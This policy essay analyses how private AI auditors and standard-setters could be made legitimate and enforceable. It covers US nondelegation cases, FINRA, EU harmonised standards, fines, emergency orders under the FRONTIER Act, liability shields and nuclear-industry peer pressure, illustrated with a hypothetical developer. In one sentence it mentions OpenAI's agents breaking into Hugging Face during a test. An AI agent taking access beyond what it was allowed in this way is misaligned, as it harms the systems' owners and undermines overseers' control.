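The current dispute is over the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private non-profit that Congress authorized in 2020 to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to approve any rule that was consistent with the law, even if it thought the rule unwise. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC told them it had no power to question the authority's views. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found this arrangement unconstitutional in 2022. Congress then gave the FTC the power to change the rules, and two appeals courts have accepted that this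 fixed the problem with rule-making.

They disagree about enforcement. In June 2026, Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan (2026), in *National Horsemen’s Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, held for the Fifth Circuit that the authority has too much power because it can investigate, search, fine and sue without asking the FTC. The authority had issued more than 3,300 enforcement rulings by then. One vet received a $5,000 fine and a 14-month ban for leaving two buckets of a newly banned substance in a trailer. The FTC can review penalties afterwards, but they normally take effect at once, and some people settle before any review. Duncan compares this to a city that lets private car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers, with the police reviewing the fines later.

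The Sixth Circuit had upheld the same law in December 2025, reasoning that the authority "lacks the final say" (Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025)). It thought the law survived a challenge to the whole scheme because the FTC could write a rule requiring the authority to get permission before it acted. Duncan thought such a rule would rewrite the statute. Parties in both cases have asked the Supreme Court to intervene, and the federal government wants it to review the Fifth Circuit's decision. The petitions were still pending in September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

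### FINRA and the proposal to copy it

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers and disciplines them, has done better in court. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can rewrite FINRA's rules, enforce them itself, remove board members for cause and withdraw FINRA's authority.

In 2022, FINRA fined the brokerage firm Alpine Securities $2.3 million and ordered its expulsion from the industry. An appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, and FINRA changed its rules accordingly. In June 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's wider challenge, which left later challenges possible (Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025)). A district judge dismissed the case in April 2026 because most of the claims were inadequately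 argued and the claim to a jury trial belonged in an appeals court (Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026)).

The judge relied heavily on the SEC's power to review what FINRA does. Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* quotes Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer for other brokers, who calls that review "symbolic at best" because the SEC works from a record FINRA's own procedures produced. A supervisor of AI auditors would face the same difficulty. If it read only the evidence an IVO had chosen to collect, it could correct the IVO's reasoning but might never learn what the IVO had missed.

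These cases matter to AI partly because Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a FINRA-style standards body in July 2026. Developers would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of releasing them in the United States. Three days after the proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan based on the same template, as Nguyen and colleagues recount.

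### What an AI scheme would need

The cases suggest a different degree of public control for each power that a private AI body might hold. The table is cautious because the Fifth Circuit could turn out to be right about enforcement.

| Power of the private body | Public control |
|---|---|
| Advising on risk | An agency makes the decision and is free to reject the advice. |
| Writing binding standards | An agency approves each standard and can change it because it prefers a different policy. |
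| Demanding records, imposing fines or suing | An agency authorizes the action before it takes effect. |
| Keeping a model off the market | An agency reviews the decision first, as the SEC now does before FINRA expels a firm. |
| Any of these, over competing developers | Nobody with a financial interest in one developer rules on its rivals. |

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would probably survive a challenge to its legitimacy, because IVOs would assess and report, while officials would license them and decide whether to restrict a model in an emergency. The duty to hire an auditor is unlikely to be the weak point, since American public companies have been required to hire auditors since the 1930s. Hadfield and Clark's private regulators would be more vulnerable, because they could write rules and penalize developers themselves. The body Hassabis proposes would also be more vulnerable if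 its refusal kept a model off the market before any official had reviewed the case.

Congress would also have to decide who appoints the people in charge. The Constitution requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint federal officers. The Fifth Circuit held that this does not apply to the horseracing authority's directors because the authority is private. Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* argues that anyone who holds significant federal power is an officer, whatever Congress calls the organisation, and urges the Supreme Court to take up this question too. Having a department head appoint the board would be safer, but it could make the body part of the government. The SEC appoints the accounting oversight board's members, and in 2010 the Supreme Court treated that board as part of the government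 and struck down rules that made its members too hard to remove.

These doctrines limit federal power. Illinois and California would have to satisfy their own constitutions.

### Private standards as European law

European courts have faced the same problem in a different form, because EU law gives legal effect to standards that private bodies write. *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016) concerned a youth centre in Dublin whose floors and walls cracked because the crushed stone beneath them contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. An Irish court asked the EU's Court of Justice how to interpret the European standard for such stone. The Court first had to decide whether it could interpret a document written by a private body.

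The EU's Court of Justice held that it could interpret harmonised standards, because the Commission's control over them makes them part of EU law even though private organisations write them. A court might therefore have to interpret EN 18286, the new standard on quality management for high-risk AI, in a dispute between a provider and a regulator.

If standards are law, people should be able to read them. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that publishes legal documents, and Right to Know, an Irish non-profit, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, saying they were under copyright. In March 2024, the Court of Justice overturned the refusal. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure, since people need to know what the law requires of a product and whether a manufacturer has met it. The Court did not decide whether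 the standards could be copyrighted, and standards bodies still sell them.

The ruling could reduce the standards bodies' sales, which help pay for their work, so a legislature that wants free standards may have to fund them. Nguyen and colleagues would go further and exclude all industry money from the writing of safety specifications, with companies paying for shared testing tools instead. This would remove one source of influence, but companies could still influence the text by supplying the most experts.

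### Who writes the standards

In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined the membership of JTC 21, the committee that writes Europe's AI standards. It found that 55% of the 143 members worked for companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society. The group has a point of view, and some of the consultants may be independent specialists. Members also don't decide alone, because national standards bodies vote on the final text. But European organisations representing consumers and trade unions can only comment on drafts, not vote, so the formal rules do little to correct the imbalance.

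The money and time required explain much of the imbalance in who takes part in setting standards. Even when anyone may join, a large company can assign an engineer to attend meetings for years, while a small charity might have one person following every European technology law.

The EU's Code of Practice drew on a broader group than JTC 21 did. According to the Commission, 13 independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and civil society groups. Critics objected that developers also had separate workshops with the drafters. The process is still a better precedent than JTC 21 for rules on catastrophic risk, because the drafters did not work for the developers and anyone can read the code for free.

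### Value questions in technical language

Even an open and balanced committee can end up deciding questions that aren't technical, such as how much risk is acceptable. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, a public agency, published limits on industrial risk in 2001. It regards a risk of death below about one in a million a year as broadly acceptable for a member of the public, and an accident that could kill 50 or more people as intolerable if the chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

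Tarn's model has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year. Across 8.2 billion people, that is a risk of about one in eight million each, well within the limit for individuals. But a 1 in 1,000 chance of the epidemic is five times the limit for accidents, and the epidemic would kill 20,000 times as many people as the accident that limit describes. The agency set these limits for industrial sites, so neither applies directly to AI, but the example shows that the choice of measure can decide the outcome even when everyone agrees on the facts. Biological evidence cannot settle whether one huge disaster is worse than the same number of separate deaths.

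Supporters of private standards can reply that public agencies also depend on industry for expertise and hear mostly from business. In a 2006 study of 40 rules from four American agencies, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee found that businesses had sent about 57% of the public comments and public interest groups about 6%. Businesses and public interest groups make up very similar shares of JTC 21's membership.

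The reply shows that government involvement does not guarantee balanced participation, but agencies have duties that private bodies usually lack. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an American agency must normally publish a proposed rule, consider comments and give reasons, and a court can overturn the final rule. Khan argues that these duties matter especially for a body that keeps updating its standards, because it is always open to influence from the most technically capable company. The duties also give companies time to plan.

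A private standard-setter could adopt most of these duties voluntarily. It could publish drafts and dissenting opinions, and explain why it rejected objections. It could also let a public authority decide how much risk is tolerable and keep to questions that experts can answer, such as how to encrypt model weights or run a fair trial of novices in a laboratory. The British agency set its limits in roughly this way, after consulting the public on a draft. This process would be slower, but the tolerable level of risk should not need to change with every new model.

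### How much of an audit report the public may see

The Public.Resource.Org ruling concerned rules, and the case for publishing rules is stronger than the case for publishing evidence about a particular company. An AI standard can be public while the test questions stay secret, since developers could otherwise train their models on the questions.

Developers reasonably argue for redacting details of audit reports that would help an attacker or a competitor, but this doesn't justify redacting a finding that is merely embarrassing. Khan observes that OpenAI's proposed exceptions for security, trade secrets and proprietary information are broad enough to cover almost anything. Khan wants someone to rule on disputed redactions, and wants developers to file the full report with a regulator.

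Nguyen and colleagues propose fixing three levels of disclosure at the start, because governments tend to expand national security secrecy when nobody has defined its limits. The public would see unclassified ratings, the developer would receive confidential findings, and people with clearances would see classified details about dangerous capabilities.

The nurse in Manila needs more than a rating. She has a strong claim to know what the IVO concluded, how confident it was, what it did not examine and whether any of its experts disagreed. She doesn't need the steps for making a pathogen, and publishing the rest would rarely help an attacker. If it would reveal a weakness that the developer had not yet fixed, the supervisor could allow a short delay.

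Accounting offers a precedent for delaying the publication of criticism. When the American accounting oversight board criticizes an audit firm's system of quality control, it keeps that part of its report secret for 12 months and never publishes it if the firm fixes the problem in that time. This gives firms a strong reason to fix problems, but clients may rely on a firm for a year without knowing its weaknesses. For AI, it would be better to publish the criticism once the developer has fixed the problem, because publication would then do little harm and would let outsiders see how often the problem recurs.

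### Is catastrophic risk too narrow?

American laws on frontier AI mostly leave out harms that people already experience, such as discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the public would not trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear. They want protected funding for assessments of AI's effects on people's rights, and suggest pairing an organisation like RAND, which does classified research, with one like the Center for Democracy and Technology.

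Khan considers the narrow definition of safety the most consequential choice in OpenAI's framework. The definition is defensible because it covers the worst outcomes, but it is convenient for a company that would rather avoid new rules on its everyday products. A short list of risks should also be easier to administer, even if some of them are hard to measure.

A wider remit has drawbacks too. An IVO that hired virologists and hackers would have no special skill in judging whether a hiring system was fair to older applicants. Every added subject would also involve more groups, each with its own reason to slow down or weaken the standard. Widening the remit could also reduce people's legal rights. Ball would allow private bodies to cover algorithmic bias, but says developers would then need matching protection from civil rights lawsuits. A person who had suffered discrimination could lose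 a claim in court because a private body had certified the developer.

A narrow remit therefore seems better for a new system of auditors, as long as it does not displace other laws. If Congress let a certificate about biological weapons shield a developer from claims about privacy or fraud, the narrow remit would be seriously unjust. The EU's Code is a reasonable compromise because it also covers harmful manipulation, which can affect many people without killing anyone.

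### Fees, queues and cartels

Private rules can also be illegitimate because they protect the companies that helped write them. Amuse on X reports that Vice President JD Vance said in September he was uneasy about frontier companies asking for regulation. The newsletter argues that a large company can absorb the fixed cost of compliance while a laboratory with 12 engineers can't.

The audit fee is a small part of this problem. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a company would need a compliance audit only after spending at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, or about $333 million a year. A $1 million annual audit would add 0.3% to that spending. Staff time would add more, but a fee of this size would not keep a company from competing at the frontier.

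Delay could do more damage. At METR's current estimate of the trend, the length of software task that the best models can complete would grow more than fivefold while a new developer waited nine months for an auditor. The July text wouldn't require an IVO's approval before release, but a scheme that did could cause such delays. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office study the supply of assessors every year. Amuse on X also proposes published waiting times, written reasons for any refusal and a right to take evidence from one assessor to another. The source is partisan, but these ideas are sensible and would help large developers as well as small ones.

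Joint standard-setting is the more direct way for established companies to exclude rivals. In 1980, an American fire-safety association was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring in buildings. Makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed 394 to 390. The association found that the steel-pipe makers had not broken its rules, but in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court refused to shield them from antitrust law. Frontier developers could try to exclude rivals by writing a standard that requires equipment or data only they have.

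Cooperation on safety can also look like a cartel when nobody intends one. Customers lose little if five developers agree on how to test whether a model helps with biological weapons. But if the developers agree to delay their next models, they restrict supply, and a court would look at that agreement much more critically, even if the delay made everyone safer. Ball notes that even sharing technical safety information directly could create antitrust risk, which is another reason for developers to use a go-between. A 2004 federal law reduces the damages that standards organisations may have to pay, but it doesn't protect the companies that take part in them.

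Public supervision would also help protect developers from antitrust suits. In 2015, the Supreme Court considered a North Carolina dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists. The board had sent at least 47 letters ordering people who were not dentists to stop whitening teeth. It claimed the state's immunity from antitrust law, but the Court rejected the claim because no state official actively supervised the board's decision. A state that wanted developers to help write binding AI standards would therefore need officials who reviewed the substance of each standard and could reject it. Signing a standard unread might satisfy the nondelegation doctrine, but it would not protect the developers from an antitrust suit.

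## Enforcement: what follows from a failed audit

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, Tarn could refuse its IVO's recommendation to restrict the unfiltered internal model. The IVO can report the refusal but can't overrule it. The report's effect depends on who reads it and what the law allows them to do.

### From a private report to a shutdown

The table lists six possible consequences of a bad audit, roughly from the mildest to the most severe.

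| Consequence | Who acts | On what evidence | How fast | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private report | The auditor | Its own findings | When the audit ends | California's AB 1405, under which only the audited company has to receive the report |
| Publication | The developer | The auditor's report, after redactions | Within 30 days | Illinois's audit law |
| Required correction | The European Commission | Its evaluation of the model, or other evidence of a breach | No fixed deadline | The EU's AI Act |
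| Fine | An attorney general, through a court | Proof that the developer broke the law | Probably months or years | Illinois's audit law |
| Loss of legal protection | The private body that certified the developer, or a court | Failure to meet the private standard | At the next audit or lawsuit | Ball's proposal |
| Restriction of a model | The US Secretary of Commerce | A preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk | At once | The FRONTIER Act |

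A private report works best on a company whose managers did not know about the problem. Tarn's managers know and disagree, so someone else has to press them, and in Illinois that could be the staff. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers must give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns, update them monthly, and send quarterly summaries to officers and directors. An engineer who agreed with the auditor could therefore bring the matter to Tarn's board.

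Publishing audit reports involves customers, investors and journalists in enforcement, but it may leave the authorities with weak evidence. The audit report is the main evidence against a developer, yet the Illinois Attorney General receives a version that the developer has redacted. DLA Piper notes that the Act gives no state body an explicit right to the full version. The Attorney General could probably obtain it during a lawsuit, but may see no reason to sue without having read it. The FRONTIER Act would avoid this problem for IVO reports, because the Under Secretary would get the full report at the same time as Tarn. Journalists would not get it, because the bill exempts these reports from freedom of information law.

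The EU has the clearest power to require a correction. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, and can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then tell the provider to comply with its duties, and to reduce a systemic risk if the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about one. The strongest measures are to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission could therefore press Tarn to replace its easy biology questions without showing that a disaster was near. Tarn's internal model may be harder to reach, because the AI Act mainly concerns models on the European market.

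### What the fines amount to

Illinois allows a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, only the Attorney General can sue, so people harmed by a violation cannot claim damages under the Act.

The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives would count each day of a violation separately, with a penalty of up to $1 million per day. Violations include breaking a safety framework, denying an IVO access and missing a report. The US Attorney General could sue, and so could any state attorney general who had opted in to receive the relevant reports.

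Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a provider of general-purpose models for breaking the rules on these models, withholding information or access, or ignoring a required correction. The fine can be up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission doesn't have to go to court first. The provider can respond to the preliminary findings and later ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine, although the Court can also increase it.

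Suppose Tarn earns $50 billion a year in revenue, or about $137 million a day.

| Maximum penalty | Amount | Share of annual revenue | Time Tarn takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 0.002% | About 11 minutes |
| Illinois, later violation | $3 million | 0.006% | About 32 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act, one violation lasting a year | $365 million | 0.73% | 2.7 days |
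| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $1.5 billion | 3% | 11 days |

Several violations at once would cost more, but a company deciding whether to break a rule will also consider what it would gain. Suppose Tarn's framework requires three more months of work on safeguards before a release, and the new model would add 10% to revenue. Waiting would cost Tarn $1.25 billion in sales. Releasing it immediately and paying $1 million a day for 90 days would cost $90 million.

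The EU's maximum fine is larger than the lost sales, but Tarn may not expect to pay it. If Tarn thought it had a 50% chance of paying the full fine, the expected cost would be $750 million, and it would still have a financial reason to release the model. That incentive would be weaker in practice because not all of the extra revenue would be profit.

An injunction could therefore matter more than a fine. The FRONTIER Act would let attorneys general ask a court to order compliance, and a court can keep increasing the penalties on a company that defies the order. Involving the states would make it harder for a developer to rely on one friendly prosecutor. But the US Attorney General could pause a state's case by suing over the same violations. For breaches of a safety framework, the state could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits, so a lenient federal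 settlement might end both cases.

### Inadequate but not imminent

None of these federal penalties would clearly apply to Tarn's refusal. The July text penalizes a developer for breaking its own framework, or for a material misrepresentation in its report to the government after an assessment. A court could fine Tarn for falsely claiming that it had restricted the internal model, but not for openly refusing to restrict it, unless the Under Secretary's rules required the correction.

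Officials can stop a model only if it poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", a much stricter test than the one an IVO applies. In the earlier example, IVO B estimated that Tarn's model had a 1 in 200 chance each year of helping someone start an epidemic. The expected loss was $50 billion a year, against $20 billion of benefits, so the model failed the adequacy test. But the chance of an epidemic in any one month was only about 1 in 2,400, which few people would call imminent. Over the six months before the next full report, the expected loss would be $25 billion and the benefits $10 billion, and officials would have no clear power to intervene.

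The bill doesn't make entirely clear how near a disaster must be for the risk of it to count as imminent. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. Read literally, this covers a present risk of a distant disaster. The Secretary of Commerce could then restrict almost any dangerous model, including one whose benefits outweighed its risks. However, an IVO must refer a model to the Secretary only if the model fails the adequacy test "in a manner that poses an imminent catastrophic risk", which implies that a model can fail without posing one. A court would probably prefer a narrower reading, especially for an emergency power.

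Representative Trahan's revision would narrow this gap by letting officials order corrections, but its prospects are uncertain. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that Trahan might proceed without Representative Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

A power to order corrections needs a threshold, and the EU's test of a serious and substantiated concern is a reasonable starting point. An official could give Tarn a chance to respond, then 30 days to restrict the model's access to its network, with daily penalties if it missed the deadline. This would be much less drastic than shutting the model down, so it should require much less proof.

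### How an emergency order would work

Suppose Tarn's IVO concludes on 1 June that the internal model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The IVO must refer the matter to the Secretary as soon as practicable and within 72 hours at most, so by 4 June. On 5 June, the Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as Tarn receives it. The Secretary needs only a preliminary determination to issue the order and can skip advance notice if there is no time to give it.

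Tarn has until 15 June to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. During that time, no court can block the provisional order unless Tarn argues that the law itself is unconstitutional. The order lapses by 20 July, 45 days after it took effect, unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order based on written findings. The final order lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it by making new findings.

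Violating an order could cost Tarn $10 million a day, about 7% of its revenue. A determined company could afford that for a while, but a person who wilfully violated the order could go to prison for up to ten years. The order would normally also cover later versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so Tarn couldn't avoid it by renaming the model.

All of this depends on one official, the Secretary, who can ignore an IVO's warning. The U.S. House of Representatives' July text would make these orders the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from improvised bans, but if the Secretary did nothing, no other federal official could restrict a model on that ground.

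### Ball's liability bargain

Ball would reward developers for accepting oversight instead of punishing them for refusing it. A developer that opts in must show a private body that it meets a heightened standard of care. In return, it gains protection from tort lawsuits, which seek compensation for wrongful harm, when customers misuse its models. The argument has five premises:

1. Developers worry about lawsuits over what customers do with their models.
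2. Protection from these lawsuits is valuable enough to make developers volunteer for oversight.
3. Private bodies can set a demanding standard of care and check that developers meet it.
4. Meeting the standard prevents at least as much harm as the threat of lawsuits would have done.
5. The government can stop private bodies from lowering their standards to attract developers.

The first two premises also determine what the public gives up. The more often courts would hold a developer responsible for a criminal's use of its model, the more the protection is worth and the more developers will volunteer, but victims will also lose more claims they could have won.

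The protection covers only misuse by customers, so it presumably would not have applied when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own test.

Premises 3 and 5 depend on the private bodies and their supervisor being competent, and on competition not making them lenient. Weil also rejects premise 4, because a company that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, while a company with a liability shield has a reason to take only the precautions that earn the shield.

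Suppose an engineer at Tarn finds that $5 million of extra monitoring would prevent $20 million a year in fraud by customers. If Tarn expected to compensate the victims, it would save money by adding the monitoring. If Tarn had a liability shield and the private standard didn't require the monitoring, adding it would cost Tarn $5 million and save it nothing.

Ball could answer that a private body can add the monitoring to its standard faster than courts can decide a case, and that competing bodies will look for such improvements. That answer works for precautions that outsiders know about. But the engineer may be the only person who has thought of this monitoring, and Tarn would have a financial reason not to mention it.

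The objection is weaker for catastrophes. Weil accepts that damages beyond a company's value add nothing to deterrence, because the company can't pay them. If Tarn were worth $500 billion, it would pay no more for an epidemic that caused $10 trillion of harm than for one that caused $500 billion. A strict private standard might do more to prevent the larger disaster than the threat of a lawsuit would. The bargain is therefore easier to justify for catastrophes than for ordinary fraud, although victims of a catastrophe should still be able to recover whatever the developer can pay.

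### Weaker protection in Connecticut and California

Connecticut and California give audited companies some help in court, but not immunity. Connecticut's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs under the state's pilot, and their certification would help companies defend themselves, according to Weil. Under California's SB 813, a company's audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from its model. According to Mondaq, the exact meaning is unclear, but a court could treat the audit as a mitigating factor.

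Suppose a hospital sues Tarn after a customer uses Tarn's model to attack the hospital's computers. Under Ball's proposal, Tarn could probably get the case dismissed if it were certified. In Connecticut, Tarn could use its certificate as part of its defence. In California, it could tell the court about its audit, but the hospital could reply that the auditor had found a weakness Tarn never fixed.

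This possibility gives Tarn a reason to fix what auditors find, but it may also make Tarn reluctant to commission an audit. Mondaq advises investors to ask questions about companies with unresolved deficiencies or no audit record, which would put some pressure on a company that avoided audits.

The weaker protection addresses most of Weil's objection to an earlier version of SB 813, which contained a shield. Tarn would still expect to pay for harm it could cheaply have prevented. Developers would have less reason to seek audits, but this matters only if audits are voluntary. A compulsory system such as Illinois's can get developers audited without offering them protection from lawsuits.

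Illinois has a different kind of safe harbour, which lets a developer comply with the state's law by following a designated federal standard that is substantially equivalent. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the federal standard must require third-party audits at least as rigorous as the state's, so a developer couldn't avoid the Illinois audit by following a federal rule that only requires disclosure.

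### Who holds the auditor to account

The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives would give licensed IVOs almost complete immunity. If a model's catastrophic risk caused harm, nobody could sue the IVO that had assessed the model, except over death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct.

The definition of wilful misconduct comes from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other products during public health emergencies. Under that definition, the IVO must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, known that it had no justification, and disregarded an obvious risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit. The victim would need clear and convincing evidence, which is more than most civil cases require. The victim also couldn't demand the IVO's documents until the IVO had had a chance to seek dismissal and the court had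 ruled on any such request.

Suppose Tarn's IVO fails to notice that a subcontractor tested the wrong model, and the model that should have been tested later helps someone start an epidemic. The victims couldn't sue the IVO, because the exception to its immunity requires wilful misconduct, not just carelessness. The exception also covers only death and serious injury, so a company that lost $2 billion in a catastrophic cyberattack couldn't sue even if the IVO had lied about the model.

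There are good reasons to give independent verification organisations (IVOs) some protection from liability. An IVO with annual fees of a few million dollars could never pay for a disaster that cost billions, and insurers might refuse to cover the risk. Without immunity, competent organisations might not apply for licences, and those that did might write long, vague reports to protect themselves in court. Even if IVOs had immunity, victims could still sue the developer, which built the model, controls it and has far more money.

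But the immunity would remove one of the few pressures on an IVO to be strict with the developer that pays it. The bill prohibits IVOs from knowingly making material misrepresentations but sets no fine for doing so. The Under Secretary could revoke an IVO's licence, and a separate federal law makes it a crime to lie to the government, but neither would compensate a victim.

Lawsuits might do less to make IVOs careful than victims would hope. Suppose the law capped an IVO's liability at $20 million, and an extra laboratory trial costing $500,000 would reduce the chance of missing a catastrophe by 1 in 1,000. The trial would save the IVO only $20,000 in expected damages, so the IVO would have no financial reason to run it. For very rare disasters, most of the pressure on IVOs to be careful has to come from the supervisor's inspections.

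Liability would be more useful against reckless auditors, partly because a supervisor may not want to admit that it licensed one. German law offers a possible compromise. It caps the liability of a listed company's auditor at €16 million for ordinary negligence but sets no cap for gross negligence. A similar rule would let an IVO insure itself against honest mistakes while leaving it fully liable if it signed for tests it had never checked. The immunity in the July text is broader than it needs to be.

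### Peer pressure and the nuclear industry

The companies that signed the White House Accord face no legal penalty for breaking it, but they risk their reputations, including among the other signatories. The American nuclear industry is a good test of how much that kind of pressure can achieve.

Nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. INPO sends teams, including staff borrowed from other utilities, to inspect each plant about every two years. It keeps its reports confidential, but it grades the plants and uses meetings of chief executives to press those whose plants did poorly. A bad grade can also raise a plant's insurance premium. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) because the executives believed that an accident at one plant could threaten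 them all.

Plants became much more reliable. A typical reactor had several unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s. Not all of this improvement was due to INPO, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and utilities earned more when their plants ran without interruption.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania better shows what peer pressure could do alone. INPO criticized its management for years with little effect. In March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a scathing assessment to the utility, whose president and chairman left in 1988. The plant did not restart until 1989. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended on the regulator's backing. Peach Bottom is only one case, but the order of events supports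 that conclusion.

The NRC also didn't have to wait until an accident was imminent. It acted because it no longer trusted the operators to run the plant safely, a reason closer to an IVO's finding of inadequacy than to the FRONTIER Act's emergency test.

The American chemical industry also tried peer pressure, but with weaker enforcement. After the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, it adopted a code called Responsible Care, which at first had no independent inspections and no explicit penalties for companies that ignored it. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in a 2000 study that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members.

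The Accord resembles early Responsible Care more than it does INPO. Its signatories have promised to hire outside auditors, but no joint team will inspect all six companies or compare their results. The Federal Trade Commission might act against a company that falsely told the public it was keeping its promises, but it would have a weaker case against one that openly dropped them.

AI companies also compete much more directly than nuclear utilities did in the 1980s. Most utilities had local monopolies, so they lost little by teaching one another how to run a plant. An AI company could gain customers from a rival's failed audit and might be reluctant to share a safety method that also made its models more useful.

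Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give the Accord legal force. That prospect may encourage companies to comply, but only if they believe a law will pass, and President Trump's praise for their "self-policing" gives them reason to doubt it. The signatories could already adopt part of INPO's approach by letting one team inspect all six companies and share the grades with their chief executives. But Peach Bottom's history suggests that a company could ignore a bad grade for years unless a regulator could act on it.
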